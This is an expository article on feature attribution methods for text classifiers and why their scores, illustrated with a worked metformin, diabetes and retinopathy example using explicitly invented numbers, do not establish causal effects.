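# Why feature attribution scores are not causal explanations: spurious correlations and co-morbidity in text classifiers

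## What is an attribution score, and what would a causal explanation be?

Feature attribution methods are used to explain individual predictions of machine learning models. They give each part of the input, such as each word in a text, a score for its contribution to the prediction. One of the best-known is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* with a medical example. A model predicts that a patient has the flu, and LIME highlights the entries in the patient's history that led to the prediction. "Sneeze" and "headache" count towards flu, and "no fatigue" counts against it. Ribeiro and colleagues write that a doctor can use this list to make an informed decision about whether to trust the model.

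Sneezing and headache are good evidence for flu, but neither causes it. The virus causes the sneezing, so a pill that stopped the sneezing would not cure the infection. Hardly anyone will misread high scores on these symptoms, because readers already know the direction of causation. Drug names, second diagnoses and laboratory tests are harder to interpret. A high score on "metformin" (a diabetes drug) in a prediction of eye disease could mean that the drug harms the eyes, treats a disease that harms the eyes, or just appears in the same notes. The reader needs other evidence to tell which.

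### From a labelled note to a scored note

Classification means assigning a category to an input (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*), and a text classifier does this for documents. Smith (2018), in *Natural Language Processing (CSE 517)*, describes the standard way to build one. Human experts label some documents, a learning algorithm constructs a classifier from them, and the user applies the classifier to new documents. In a hospital, the patient's record may already contain the label. *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers* (2026) trained ModernBERT, a language model, to predict the length of a patient's hospital stay using only the free text of the discharge summary.

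*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) describes the training step formally. Given n pairs of an input x and a target y, such as a note and a diagnosis, the algorithm looks for a function f whose output f(x) is close to y on these pairs and which also predicts well on new inputs whose y is unknown. This procedure does not refer to causes, so the algorithm can use any feature that lowers the prediction error, whatever the reason the feature and the label go together.

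Before a language model can process a note, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attribution method then returns one number per token. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, describes an explanation as a list of d real numbers that divides the credit or blame for the prediction f(x) among the input's d features.

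The methods differ in how they arrive at the numbers, but one of the simplest, used in *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026), is to replace a single token with a neutral mask and record how far the predicted probability falls. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.90 for flu on the note "sneezing, headache, no fatigue". If the probability drops to 0.70 when a mask covers "sneezing", that token scores +0.20. If it rises to 0.95 when a mask covers "no", that token scores −0.05. (These figures are invented.)

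Clinicians rarely see attribution scores as bare numbers. *CHiRPE* (2026) gave clinicians explanations that included transcripts with coloured words. Red words pushed the prediction towards the high-risk class, blue words pushed it towards the control class, and darker shades showed stronger influence. Such a transcript looks as if a colleague had underlined the important findings, which probably explains much of the misreading.

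In *Behind the [MASK]* (2026), a study of models that detect dementia from transcripts, a positive score means that a token counts towards the dementia class, and a negative score means that it counts against it. The paper cautions that the scores are not probabilities and that nobody should interpret them as clinical effect sizes, which measure how much an exposure or treatment changes a real outcome. Each score also applies to only one occurrence of a token in one text. The same word can score differently in the next note, or later in the same one, because the surrounding words are different.

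### Correlation, confounding and intervention

Loosely speaking, two things correlate when observing one helps predict the other. P(Y | X) is the probability of an outcome Y among the cases where X is observed. If X and Y correlate, P(Y | X) differs from one value of X to another.

Sheehan and Didelez (2019), in *Epidemiology, genetic epidemiology and Mendelian randomisation*, illustrate the difference between correlation and cause with stained fingers. People with stained fingers get lung cancer more often than people with clean ones. In the causal diagram, arrows run from smoking to stained fingers and to lung cancer, but no arrow joins the stains and the cancer. Smoking is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things correlate although neither causes the other. An insurer could reasonably use stained fingers to predict cancer, even though cleaning them would not prevent it.

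Handing out soap is an intervention because it sets the state of the fingers from outside, whereas observation only records it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes an intervention as do(X = x), and P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y if X were set to x for everyone. On the diagram, intervening on the fingers erases the arrow from smoking to fingers. The state of the fingers then gives no information about whether a person smokes, and so none about cancer. P(cancer | do(fingers)) is therefore the same for stained and clean fingers, although P(cancer | fingers) differs between them.

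Sheehan and Didelez define the average causal effect of X on Y as the expected value of Y under do(X = x₂) minus its expected value under do(X = x₁). For a yes-or-no outcome, this is the difference between two risks, which is zero in the stained-fingers example. A randomised trial in which all participants follow their instructions measures both risks directly, because the experimenter sets X independently of the patient's characteristics.

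Flu and sneezing correlate because flu causes sneezing, and no third thing needs to cause both. A model that predicts flu from sneezing therefore uses a consequence of the thing it predicts. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, points out that ordinary probability theory cannot express the sentence "symptoms do not cause diseases". P(disease | symptom) describes how the two go together, and we could write the same expression if symptoms did cause diseases. The geneticist Sewall Wright faced this problem in the 1920s. He could write y = βx + u, where x is the severity of the disease, y is the severity of the symptom and u is everything else that affects the symptom. But the equation can be rearranged as x = (y − u)/β, which looks as though the symptom produced the disease. Wright therefore paired his equations with diagrams in which arrows point from cause to effect.

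More records would not help. Pearl notes that we cannot learn from the joint distribution of symptoms and diseases whether curing the symptoms would cure the disease, even with data on the whole population. We also need a causal assumption, such as the absence of an arrow between fingers and lungs, which has to come from an experiment or from knowledge of the subject. A causal model is a set of such assumptions precise enough to calculate with. It predicts the effects of interventions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* entry explains, and it also settles counterfactual claims, which are about what would have happened if things had been different. A causal explanation of a patient's illness would therefore name a condition, drug or exposure, estimate how much the patient's risk would have changed if that factor had been different, and state the assumptions behind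 the estimate.

Anyone with access to a trained classifier can intervene on it by deleting a word from the input and running it again. The resulting change in the prediction is a real effect, and Sarpong and Commey define a "causal feature effect" this way, as the change in the prediction under an outside intervention on a feature. Some attribution scores can therefore fairly be said to describe causes of the model's output. But changing a feature can affect the output without having any effect on the patient. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a genetic condition that shows in a person's behaviour. Treating the behaviour would change an input to the model, and therefore the prediction, but would not change the condition.

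### Three claims that one score may seem to support

When a word in a clinical note receives a high score, a reader may come away believing any of the following:

- the model's output depends on the word;
- the word correlates with the outcome;
- the thing that the word names causes the outcome.

For "sneeze" in the flu illustration, the first two are plausible and the last is false.

We can test whether the output depends on a word using only the model, by editing the text, running the model again and comparing the outputs. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that, for a broad class of methods, a high attribution score does not establish this dependence. A positive score does not in general imply that increasing the feature would increase the output, and a score of zero does not imply that the output is insensitive to the feature, because quite different patterns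 of model behaviour can produce the same score.

A word's correlation with the outcome is a property of the data, measured by comparing how often the outcome occurs with the word and without it, preferably in records from the place where the model will be used. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The model's output depended on the word, which did correlate with the class in that collection, but the word has nothing to do with Christianity or atheism, so there was no reason to expect the correlation elsewhere.

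Attribution was especially useful here because it exposed a defect that accuracy alone had hidden. Readers could recognize the defect because they already knew that "Posting" is irrelevant to religious belief. The doctor in the flu illustration has to make the same check using medical knowledge, but Haufe and colleagues doubt that this is as simple as Ribeiro and colleagues suppose. They show that even a well-built model can give weight to a feature that has no statistical connection with the outcome, so a surprising word on the list doesn't necessarily mean the model is wrong.

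Evidence that the named thing causes the outcome has to come from outside both the text and the model, either from a randomised trial or from observational data combined with stated causal assumptions. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, shows how attribution scores can mislead without such evidence. The article, part of the documentation for SHAP, another widely used attribution tool, simulates a company that wants its subscribers to renew. The model learns that customers who report more software bugs are more likely to renew, and the SHAP scores show bug reports raising the prediction. Dillon and colleagues built the simulation, so they know that reporting a bug has no effect on renewal and that encountering one makes renewal less likely. The confounder is how much a customer needs the product, because customers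 who need it use it heavily, report its bugs and renew anyway.

That model works as a forecast. Dillon and colleagues distinguish prediction tasks, which need only a stable correlation, from causal tasks, where someone plans to change a feature in order to change the outcome. The finance department can use the model to estimate next year's revenue, but the engineering department should not add bugs to increase it. In a hospital, estimating which patients will probably go blind is a prediction task, while deciding which drug to stop is a causal task.

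Published work does mix these claims up. Sarpong and Commey list three kinds of statement that have appeared in applied papers: that a feature caused the prediction, that raising the feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its score, and that one feature matters more than another "for the underlying phenomenon". They hold that no standard attribution method supports any of these without strong assumptions about how the data arose. That seems too strict for the first two, which anyone can check by changing the input and running the model, without a theory of the disease. They are right about the third, because running the model again can't test a claim about the underlying phenomenon.

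People also want explanations to answer different questions. In examples from Haufe and colleagues, a developer wants to know which features the model uses so they can drop the rest, a physician wants assurance that a clinical model does not rely on confounded features without biological relevance, and a regulator wants to know whether sex or race unduly affects hiring decisions. Haufe and colleagues conclude that no single explanation can answer all of these questions.

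### A running example: metformin, diabetes and the retina

The following example is invented, with round numbers so that readers can check each claim by arithmetic. Retinopathy is damage to the retina, and diabetes is a common cause of it. Metformin is a drug that lowers blood sugar, and doctors prescribe it to many people with diabetes. In the example, 20% of patients have diabetes. Retinopathy occurs in 30% of the patients with diabetes and in 2% of the others, and diabetes causes the whole difference. We also assume that metformin has no effect on the eyes. Real pharmacology may be more complicated, but this assumption fixes the correct causal answer in advance.

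The causal diagram has the same shape as the one for stained fingers. It has arrows from diabetes to retinopathy and from diabetes to metformin, but none from metformin to retinopathy.

The classifier never sees the patient, only the note. The note of a patient with diabetes contains the word "metformin" with probability 0.8 and the word "diabetes" with probability 0.6. The two words appear independently of each other and of the state of the patient's eyes. The notes of all other patients contain neither word. Among 10,000 patients, then, 2,000 have diabetes and 8,000 do not, and the notes fall into four groups:

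| Words in the note | Notes | Patients with retinopathy | Share with retinopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "metformin" and "diabetes" | 960 | 288 | 0.30 |
| "metformin" only | 640 | 192 | 0.30 |
| "diabetes" only | 240 | 72 | 0.30 |
| neither | 8,160 | 208 | 0.0255 |

The last row takes a moment's work. A patient with diabetes has a note with neither word with probability 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, which makes 160 such patients, and 30% of them, or 48, have retinopathy. The 8,000 patients without diabetes add another 160 cases. That gives 208 cases in 8,160 notes, or about 0.0255, slightly above the 2% risk of a patient without diabetes because a few people with diabetes are hidden in the group. As a formula:

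P(retinopathy | neither word) = (0.2 × 0.08 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.02) / (0.2 × 0.08 + 0.8) ≈ 0.0255

A classifier whose only inputs are these two words must give the same output for all notes in the same row. The output with the smallest average squared error is the share of patients in that row who have the disease. The best possible classifier therefore outputs 0.30 whether one or both words appear, and about 0.0255 if neither does.

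For "metformin", only two of the three claims are true. Deleting the word from a note that does not also contain "diabetes" lowers the output from 0.30 to 0.0255, so the output depends on it. Retinopathy occurs in 30% of the patients whose notes contain the word and in 3.3% of the rest (280 of 8,400), so the word correlates with the disease. The causal claim is false because the example assumes that the drug does not cause retinopathy. For "diabetes", all three claims are true, but its correlation with retinopathy is a little weaker, 30% against 4.5% (400 of 8,800), because doctors in this example write down the drug more often than the diagnosis. Replacing either word with the other does not change the classifier's output.

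## How do attribution methods score the words of a text?

The classifier in the running example outputs 0.30 for a note that contains both "metformin" and "diabetes", and it would still output 0.30 if either word were missing. Some attribution methods give each word a score of 0 and others give each about 0.137, and both numbers follow correctly from their formulas. Sarpong and Commey trace such differences to five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference input the method compares the text with, which path leads from that reference to the text, which altered texts count as nearby, and what quantity a method passes back through the layers of a network. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions.

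In the formulas below, x is a text of n tokens and f(x) is the model's output for one class. That output can be a probability or a logit, which is the raw score the software converts into a probability. The examples use probabilities.

### Leave-one-out

The simplest method is the subtraction that scored the words of the flu note:

score(i) = f(x) − f(x without token i)

This method is also called occlusion or erasure. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, used it on networks that classify the sentiment of sentences from film reviews. Their slightly different formula measures the proportional change in the log-likelihood of the correct label when a word is removed. Scores are positive for words that help the model predict the correct label and negative for words that push it towards the wrong one. In the unfavourable sentence "flat,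 but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", the word "revelatory" scored −0.90, because the model did much better without it. The correct label for a new patient is not known yet, so the plain difference in output is the version to use.

Software can "remove" a word by deleting it, replacing it with a mask token or an "unknown word" token, or setting the numbers that represent it to zero. Deleting "no" from "no fatigue" turns the note into a report of fatigue, while masking it leaves a gap before "fatigue", which a language model may treat quite differently. A leave-one-out score therefore shows whether the output would change if we made that particular edit and kept the rest of the text the same.

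### Gradients and word embeddings

Gradient methods began with images. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear model, whose score for an image I is w·I + b. The size of each weight in w shows how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near a given image. The weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. If a pixel's derivative is large, a small change to that pixel changes the score a lot.

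Gradient methods need inputs that can change by small amounts, as the brightness of a pixel can. Words cannot change this way, so gradient methods for text work on embeddings. The first layer of a language model replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers learned during training. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) writes the embedding of the token in position t as the sum of two lists, one looked up in a table for that token and one that encodes the position. These numbers can change smoothly, so the output has a derivative with respect to each of them. However, most points near the embedding of "metformin" do not correspond to any word.

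*Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015) applied the gradient method to text in this way:

gradient(i) = ∂f/∂eᵢ, where eᵢ is the embedding of token i

The embeddings in that study had 60 dimensions, so each token received 60 derivatives, but a coloured transcript needs one number per token. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) lists the usual ways to get it: add up the absolute values, take the length of the list as a vector (the L2 norm), or take the mean. The first two are never negative, so they cannot show whether a token counts for or against the class. In every version, the score describes how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in the token's embedding, not what would happen if the token were absent.

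An example from the 2015 study shows the difference. A simple recurrent network correctly classified "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" as very negative, yet all the large derivatives were in the clause about the plot. The network must have used "I hate the movie", since it labelled the plot clause alone as positive. The study's explanation is that first derivatives only roughly approximate a word's contribution when the model is strongly non-linear.

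Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the products:

score(i) = (∂f/∂eᵢ) · eᵢ

In a linear model, weight times value is exactly what a feature adds to the output. In a network, gradient times input estimates how far the output would fall if the token's embedding shrank to zero, assuming the slope stays the same all the way. The score can be positive or negative, and it can rank words very differently from the plain gradient. In one film-review sentence from Bastings and colleagues, the token "eastwood" had the highest score by gradient length and the lowest by gradient times input, for the same model and the same prediction.

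### Integrated gradients

The slope often changes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates the problem with a function of one variable that rises steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the output is 1 but the gradient is 0, so x gets no credit even though increasing it from 0 raised the output from 0 to 1.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′. It averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

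score(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 between 0 and 1, and 0 between 1 and 2. The average slope is 0.5, and 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is the full rise in the output. For a real network, the software approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough. For text, the formula gives one value for each dimension of a token's embedding, and the token's score is the sum of these values.

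The baseline is meant to represent a text without information. Sundararajan and colleagues set all the embeddings to zero. They concede that no valid text looks like this, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector naturally represents a word of no importance. Others use the embedding of a mask, padding or "unknown word" token, or an average embedding. In *Shapley in Context*, a study of financial texts, Chen and Guo (2026) object to the method itself because it assumes continuous inputs, whereas words are discrete. The score depends partly on the model's outputs for points halfway between a blank and "metformin", even though no note could produce those outputs.

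Integrated gradients can still expose strange behaviour in a classifier. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a classifier that predicts what type of answer a question calls for, and found that "charles" counted as a sign of a yes-or-no question. They call this an undesirable correlation.

### LIME

LIME, the method behind the flu example, needs no gradients. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a text by a list of ones and zeros that records which words are present. LIME makes many copies of the text, each with a random set of words removed, and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a linear model g that predicts the outputs from the ones and zeros, and the weights of g are the scores. Formally, it minimises

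Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

where z is a shortened copy, z′ is its list of ones and zeros, and π(z) is a weight that is larger for copies closer to the original. Ribeiro and colleagues use π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between copy and original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off. They also cap the number of words in g at K so that people can take in the result. A word that LIME leaves out may therefore still matter to the model. It just did not make the list.

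LIME fits a linear model that uses a few of the text's words to imitate the classifier on copies of that text with words removed. The scores are the linear model's weights. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear model if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the text, and they suggest measuring the fit on the shortened copies and reporting it. Two runs can give different scores because LIME draws the copies at random.

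### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide what a team earns among its members. For a text, the words are the team and the earnings are the model's output. We start with no words and add them one at a time. Each word receives credit for the change in output at the moment it enters, and its score is its average credit over all possible orders:

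φᵢ = Σ over S of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

S runs over all sets of words that do not contain word i, |S| is the number of words in S, and v(S) is the output when only the words in S are present. The factorial fraction is the share of orderings of the words in which exactly the words in S come before word i.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on this formula. They noticed that six existing methods, LIME among them, all explain a prediction as a base value plus one number for each feature that is present. They then proved that only one way of choosing these numbers has three properties at once:

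- the base value and the scores add up to the model's output;
- a missing feature scores zero;
- if the model changes so that a feature contributes more, or the same, in every combination, the feature's score does not fall.

The numbers that have all three are the Shapley values.

The proof does not specify v(S) for a model that cannot accept a text with missing words. SHAP replaces the missing words many times with samples from background data, usually the training set, and averages the model's outputs. The replacements can depend on the words that are present (conditional Shapley values) or ignore them (interventional Shapley values), and the choice matters when words tend to appear together. Chen and Guo instead use one fixed replacement text, called a baseline. They explain how FinBERT, a language model for financial text, rates a sentence about a company's strong earnings, using a neutral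 sentence about a financial statement as the baseline. To score "strong", they compare the output with and without this word, once with "earnings" in the sentence and once with "financial statement", and average the two differences.

A text of 20 words has more than a million sets S, so exact calculation is possible only for very short texts. Lundberg and Lee's shortcut, Kernel SHAP, fits a weighted linear model to shortened copies, as LIME does, but uses the weights

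π(z′) = (n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)]

where k is the number of words that a copy keeps and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. With these weights the regression returns the Shapley values. Ribeiro and colleagues had picked LIME's weights by rule of thumb, and with those it generally does not.

### Attention weights

Most current language models are transformers, which combine information from different tokens through a mechanism called attention. An attention layer computes three vectors from each token's embedding, a query, a key and a value, and works out how well the query q of one token matches the key k of every other:

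αₜ = exp(q·kₜ/√d) / Σᵤ exp(q·kᵤ/√d)

Here d is the length of the vectors q and k. The weights αₜ are positive and add up to one, and the layer's output is the weighted average of the value vectors. In many classifiers, the query that matters for the prediction belongs to a special token that the software adds to the text. Each layer usually has several such mechanisms, called heads. People who use attention as an explanation average the weights over the heads or take the largest one. They don't have to run the model again, because it has already computed the weights.

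The weight αₜ is the share of a token's value vector that enters the average. It does not measure that vector's effect on the prediction, which depends on the vector's content and on the layers above. It also cannot show that a word counts against a class. Lopardo and colleagues compared several methods on one sentence that a sentiment model had classified. All of them ranked "questionable" as highly significant, but only LIME and gradient times input showed that it counted against a positive rating. Only the attention scores ranked "popular" first.

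Researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. As Lopardo and colleagues recount, Jain and Wallace reported in 2019 that attention weights correlated poorly with gradient and leave-one-out scores, and that quite different weights could produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights without retraining the rest of the model, so the altered weights did not belong to any model that training would produce. Lopardo and colleagues side with the critics of attention as an explanation, based on a mathematical analysis of a transformer with a single attention layer. Larger models have many layers, which makes it even harder to relate one layer's weights to the prediction.

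### Completeness and linearity

An attribution method is complete if the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(x) − f(x′)

If the method uses background data, the average prediction on those data replaces f(x′). Game theorists call completeness "efficiency", and Lundberg and Lee call it "local accuracy". In Chen and Guo's example, FinBERT's score is 0.94 for the original sentence and −0.04 for the baseline sentence, a difference of 0.98. The attribution scores are 0.95 for "strong", 0.05 for "earnings" and −0.02 for "for this quarter", which also sum to 0.98. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) supports completeness because each score can then be interpreted as a portion of the change in output.

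Linearity concerns combinations of models. If a hospital averages the outputs of two classifiers, a linear method gives each word the average of its scores for the two classifiers. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* uses a related definition: if a model just adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both linearity and completeness, although the proof of completeness for integrated gradients needs stricter smoothness conditions than Sundararajan and colleagues stated. Leave-one-out and the signed gradient are linear, because subtraction and differentiation preserve sums, but their scores need not add up to any particular value.

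| Method | What the score measures | What stands in for an absent word | Complete? | Linear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Change in output when this word alone goes | Nothing, a mask or a zero vector | No | Yes |
| Gradient | Sensitivity to a tiny change in the embedding | No word is absent | No | Only with signs kept |
| Gradient times input | Estimated fall in output if the embedding shrank to zero | A zero vector, by extrapolation | No | Yes |
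| Integrated gradients | Share of the rise along the line from the baseline | The baseline embedding | Yes | Yes |
| LIME | Weight in the best short imitation of the model near this text | Nothing or a mask | No | No |
| Shapley values, SHAP | Average change in output when the word enters in random order | A baseline text or background data | Yes | Yes |
| Attention | Share of the token's value vector in a layer's average | No word is absent | No | No |

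Completeness ensures that the scores add up to the whole rise in output. It doesn't determine how much of that rise each word should get, and it doesn't ensure that a score predicts what happens when someone edits the text. The proof in *Impossibility Theorems* applies to complete and linear methods.

### The two words of the running example

We can now score the note that contains both "metformin" and "diabetes". The classifier outputs 0.30 if at least one of the words is present and 0.0255 if neither is. Leave-one-out gives

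score("metformin") = 0.30 − 0.30 = 0

and the same for "diabetes", because whichever word we remove, the other still triggers the high output.

For the Shapley values, take a note with neither word as the baseline. There are only two orders in which the words can enter:

| Order | Credit for "metformin" | Credit for "diabetes" |
|---|---|---|
| "metformin", then "diabetes" | 0.30 − 0.0255 = 0.2745 | 0.30 − 0.30 = 0 |
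| "diabetes", then "metformin" | 0.30 − 0.30 = 0 | 0.30 − 0.0255 = 0.2745 |
| Average | about 0.137 | about 0.137 |

Whichever word comes first gets all the credit, and each comes first half the time. The scores add up to 0.2745, as completeness requires.

Both answers are correct, but they address different questions, and people go wrong when they take one for the other. Leave-one-out tests whether the prediction would change if the doctor had left out the word "metformin", and here it would not. Shapley values divide the rise from 0.0255 to 0.30 between the two words, and an equal split is the only reasonable division because the classifier treats them alike. The classifier can still use "metformin" despite its leave-one-out score of 0, since the same word scores 0.2745 in a note without "diabetes". Deleting "metformin" from this note would leave the output unchanged, even though its Shapley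 value is 0.137.

The gradient methods divide in the same way. They need a smooth function, so let m and d be numbers between 0 and 1 that measure how far each word is present, and let

f(m, d) = 0.0255 + 0.2745 × (m + d − m × d)

This matches the classifier for all four kinds of note. The slope with respect to m is 0.2745 × (1 − d), which is 0 when "diabetes" is fully present. Gradient and gradient times input therefore give both words 0, as leave-one-out does. On the straight line from neither word to both, 1 − d falls from 1 to 0 and averages 0.5, so integrated gradients gives each word 0.137. It matches the Shapley values here because the example is symmetric. Sundararajan and colleagues show that the two methods give different results for the function min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁ because it is the smaller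 number and alone determines the minimum, while the Shapley method splits the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result.

LIME can give scores in between. If the four possible copies of the note have equal weight, the fitted linear model gives each word 0.137. If the full note instead has weight 1, the copies with one word 0.5 each, and the copy with neither word 0.1, the scores drop to about 0.055, because the only copy with a low output now has little weight. If the user asks for a list of one word, LIME drops either "metformin" or "diabetes", and the classifier's outputs give no reason to keep one over the other. Attention weights can't be determined from these outputs, since two transformers could produce the same outputs with different attention weights.

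The choice of baseline also changes the scores, even when the classifier and the note stay the same. If SHAP uses all 10,000 notes as background data, the starting point rises from 0.0255 to the average output, 0.076. Each word then scores (0.30 − 0.076)/2 = 0.112.

Every method except attention and LIME's one-word list gives "diabetes" and "metformin" equal scores, although in this example diabetes damages the retina and metformin does not affect it. Symmetry, one of the axioms that define Shapley values, requires equal scores for any two words that change the output equally when added to any combination of the other words. A drug that accompanies a disease therefore gets the same Shapley value as the disease whenever the model uses the two words interchangeably.

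### Large language models with random outputs

FinBERT returns the same probabilities every time it processes the same sentence, so the formulas apply to it directly. A chatbot, however, writes its answer by drawing tokens at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and each answer is a text instead of a number.

Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, computed Shapley values for prompts that list a patient's symptoms and ask which disease the patient most likely has. They treated each symptom as one feature. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini answered the full prompt and then versions with some symptoms left out. They scored each version by how similar its answer was to the answer to the full prompt, using embeddings of the two answers. A symptom scores high if leaving it out makes the answer less similar. The score is only loosely related to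 the probability of a disease, because two answers can name different diseases in nearly the same words.

Random outputs break completeness. The proof that Shapley values add up correctly relies on cancellation: when we sum the scores of all the features, the output for each partial set of features appears with a plus sign in some places and with a minus sign in others. If the software runs the model afresh each time, these outputs differ slightly and no longer cancel. Suppose a chatbot estimates the risk of retinopathy from notes like those in the running example, with these invented results:

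| Words in the prompt | Output while scoring "metformin" | Output while scoring "diabetes" |
|---|---|---|
| both | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| "metformin" only | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| "diabetes" only | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| neither | 0.02 | 0.03 |

"Metformin" scores ½ × [(0.31 − 0.02) + (0.30 − 0.28)] = 0.155, and "diabetes" scores ½ × [(0.30 − 0.03) + (0.31 − 0.29)] = 0.145. The two scores add up to 0.30, but the difference between "both" and "neither" is 0.28 in each column.

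Naudot and colleagues restore completeness by caching the model's first answer for each set of features and reusing it whenever that set comes up again. They warn that this may lead users to think the model is steadier than it is. Running the model several times per set and averaging the answers reduces the noise, but does not restore exact completeness if the software computes fresh averages each time. Two other guarantees still hold, but only for measured effects. Features with equal measured effects get equal scores, and a feature with no measured effect gets zero. But because the model's outputs vary randomly, even a symptom that has no influence on the model will rarely have a measured effect of exactly zero.

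Caching also saves money by reducing the number of model runs. With ten symptoms, the full Shapley calculation takes 10,240 runs without a cache and 1,024 with one, while leave-one-out takes 11. Naudot and colleagues also tried computing Shapley values within a window of three neighbouring symptoms that slides along the list. This takes much less computation than the full calculation but loses completeness and symmetry. In their experiment, the cached version stayed closest to the full Shapley values, leave-one-out fluctuated most, and the sliding window fell in between. Their runtime comparison covered prompts with four to ten symptoms. A hospital note has hundreds or thousands of tokens, so computing Shapley values for one requires grouping the words into larger units or sampling the combinations at random, which adds noise.

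### What goes into the formulas

*Impossibility Theorems* writes an attribution method in general form as Φ(f, μ, x), a function of the model f, the baseline or background data μ and the text x. Every method above fits this form. Leave-one-out uses the model, the text and a replacement for the missing word. The gradient and attention weights use only the model and the text. Integrated gradients adds a baseline, LIME adds shortened copies of the same text, and SHAP adds background data. The chatbot version gets a number out of the model in a different way but adds no new kind of input. Even computing "interventional" Shapley values changes only the model's input, not the patient.

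This list does not include a causal diagram of the patients, and we can use the running example to check that the omission matters. At a hypothetical second hospital, every patient with diabetes takes metformin. Diabetes does not directly harm the eyes there, but the drug alone damages the retina and raises the risk of retinopathy from 2% to 30%. Doctors write their notes the same way as at the first hospital.

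The 10,000 notes and their outcomes then have the same distribution as in the original example. The best classifier, the baseline and the background data are also the same, so every method gives "metformin" the same score in both hospitals. Yet taking patients off metformin would not change their risk of retinopathy in the original hospital, while in the second it would cut that risk from 30% to 2%.

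## Why can a word with no causal role score high?

Metformin damages the retina only in the second hospital, but a classifier trained in either hospital learns to raise its output when the word "metformin" appears, because the word makes predictions more accurate in both.

### What training rewards

The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of a model trained only for accuracy to sort photographs into land birds and water birds. The model receives photographs and labels, but no information about what makes a bird a water bird. Most water birds in the photographs have water behind them, so the model often relies on the background and then makes mistakes on land birds beside a lake. The correlation between background and label is spurious because the background neither causes nor defines the label. A spurious correlation that a trained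 model relies on is called a shortcut.

We might hope that a model would ignore the background if the bird itself was informative enough. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, calculated the best weights for a simple linear model and found otherwise. Their model has a core feature, which helps to determine the outcome, and a spurious feature, which is a noisy copy of the outcome and stops tracking it outside the training data. Other influences on the outcome have variance σ²core, and the noise in the copy has variance σ²spu. The training error is smallest when the core feature has the weight

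α = σ²spu / (σ²core + σ²spu)

and the spurious feature has the rest, 1 − α. If σ²core is 4 and σ²spu is 1, the core feature gets 0.2 and the spurious feature 0.8. The average squared error is then 0.8, compared with 1 if the spurious feature had all the weight and 4 if the core feature had it all. The spurious feature gets no weight only if the core feature predicts the outcome perfectly, which hardly ever happens in medicine.

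A real network may not use every correlation in its training data. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of shortcuts in text classifiers, separates the attributes that correlate with a label from the possibly smaller set that the trained model relies on. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, models tend to rely more on features that are easy to learn or contain little noise. Drug names are often both, since a drug has one or two names while doctors can describe a disease in many ways. A model can also give weight to a suppressor variable, a feature that has no correlation with the outcome but helps cancel noise in another feature.

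### The drug and the word

We can now calculate what metformin does to the retina in the first hospital. Under do(metformin), every patient takes the drug. A fifth of them still have diabetes and a 30% risk of retinopathy, and the others still have a 2% risk:

P(retinopathy | do(metformin)) = 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.076

The sum is also 0.076 under do(no metformin), because the drug does not affect the eyes. The average causal effect is therefore 0.076 − 0.076 = 0.

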